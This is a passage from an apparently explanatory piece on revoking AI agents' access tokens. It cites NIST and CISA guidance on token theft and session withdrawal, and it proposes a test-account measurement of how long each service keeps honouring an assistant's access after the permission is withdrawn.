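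The NIST and CISA guidance on preventing token theft and forgery also applies to tokens that AI agents use, but it doesn't cover the wider risks of giving agents access, which the two agencies are still working on. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, cloud providers are responsible for protecting keys and issuing tokens securely, and customers are responsible for configuring the services and reviewing permissions. An assistant could therefore keep its access to a budget sheet because the customer forgot to remove it, even if the provider did everything right.

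A one-hour limit would improve on the day-long access token in the ID-JAG draft's example, but it would still permit the 50-minute gap. An earlier draft of the guidance, NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), said that cutting off all of a user's access tokens may be technically impossible when services check tokens on their own. It required issuers to be able to end sessions after a suspected compromise and to pass a withdrawal on to connected systems, and it advised agencies and providers to consider shared signals.

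Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, recommends measuring the time from the command to withdraw access until the last important system denies it. The command alone isn't enough. In a recent CISA exercise, testers turned a stolen refresh token into a new application credential, which survived the organisation's first response because that response dealt only with the user.

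The employer could use a test account to run the same measurement on the assistant. It would withdraw the permission at 2:10 and let the assistant keep trying to open the quotation, read the sheet and order a printer from a test version of Acme's shop. The employer would note when each company first refused.
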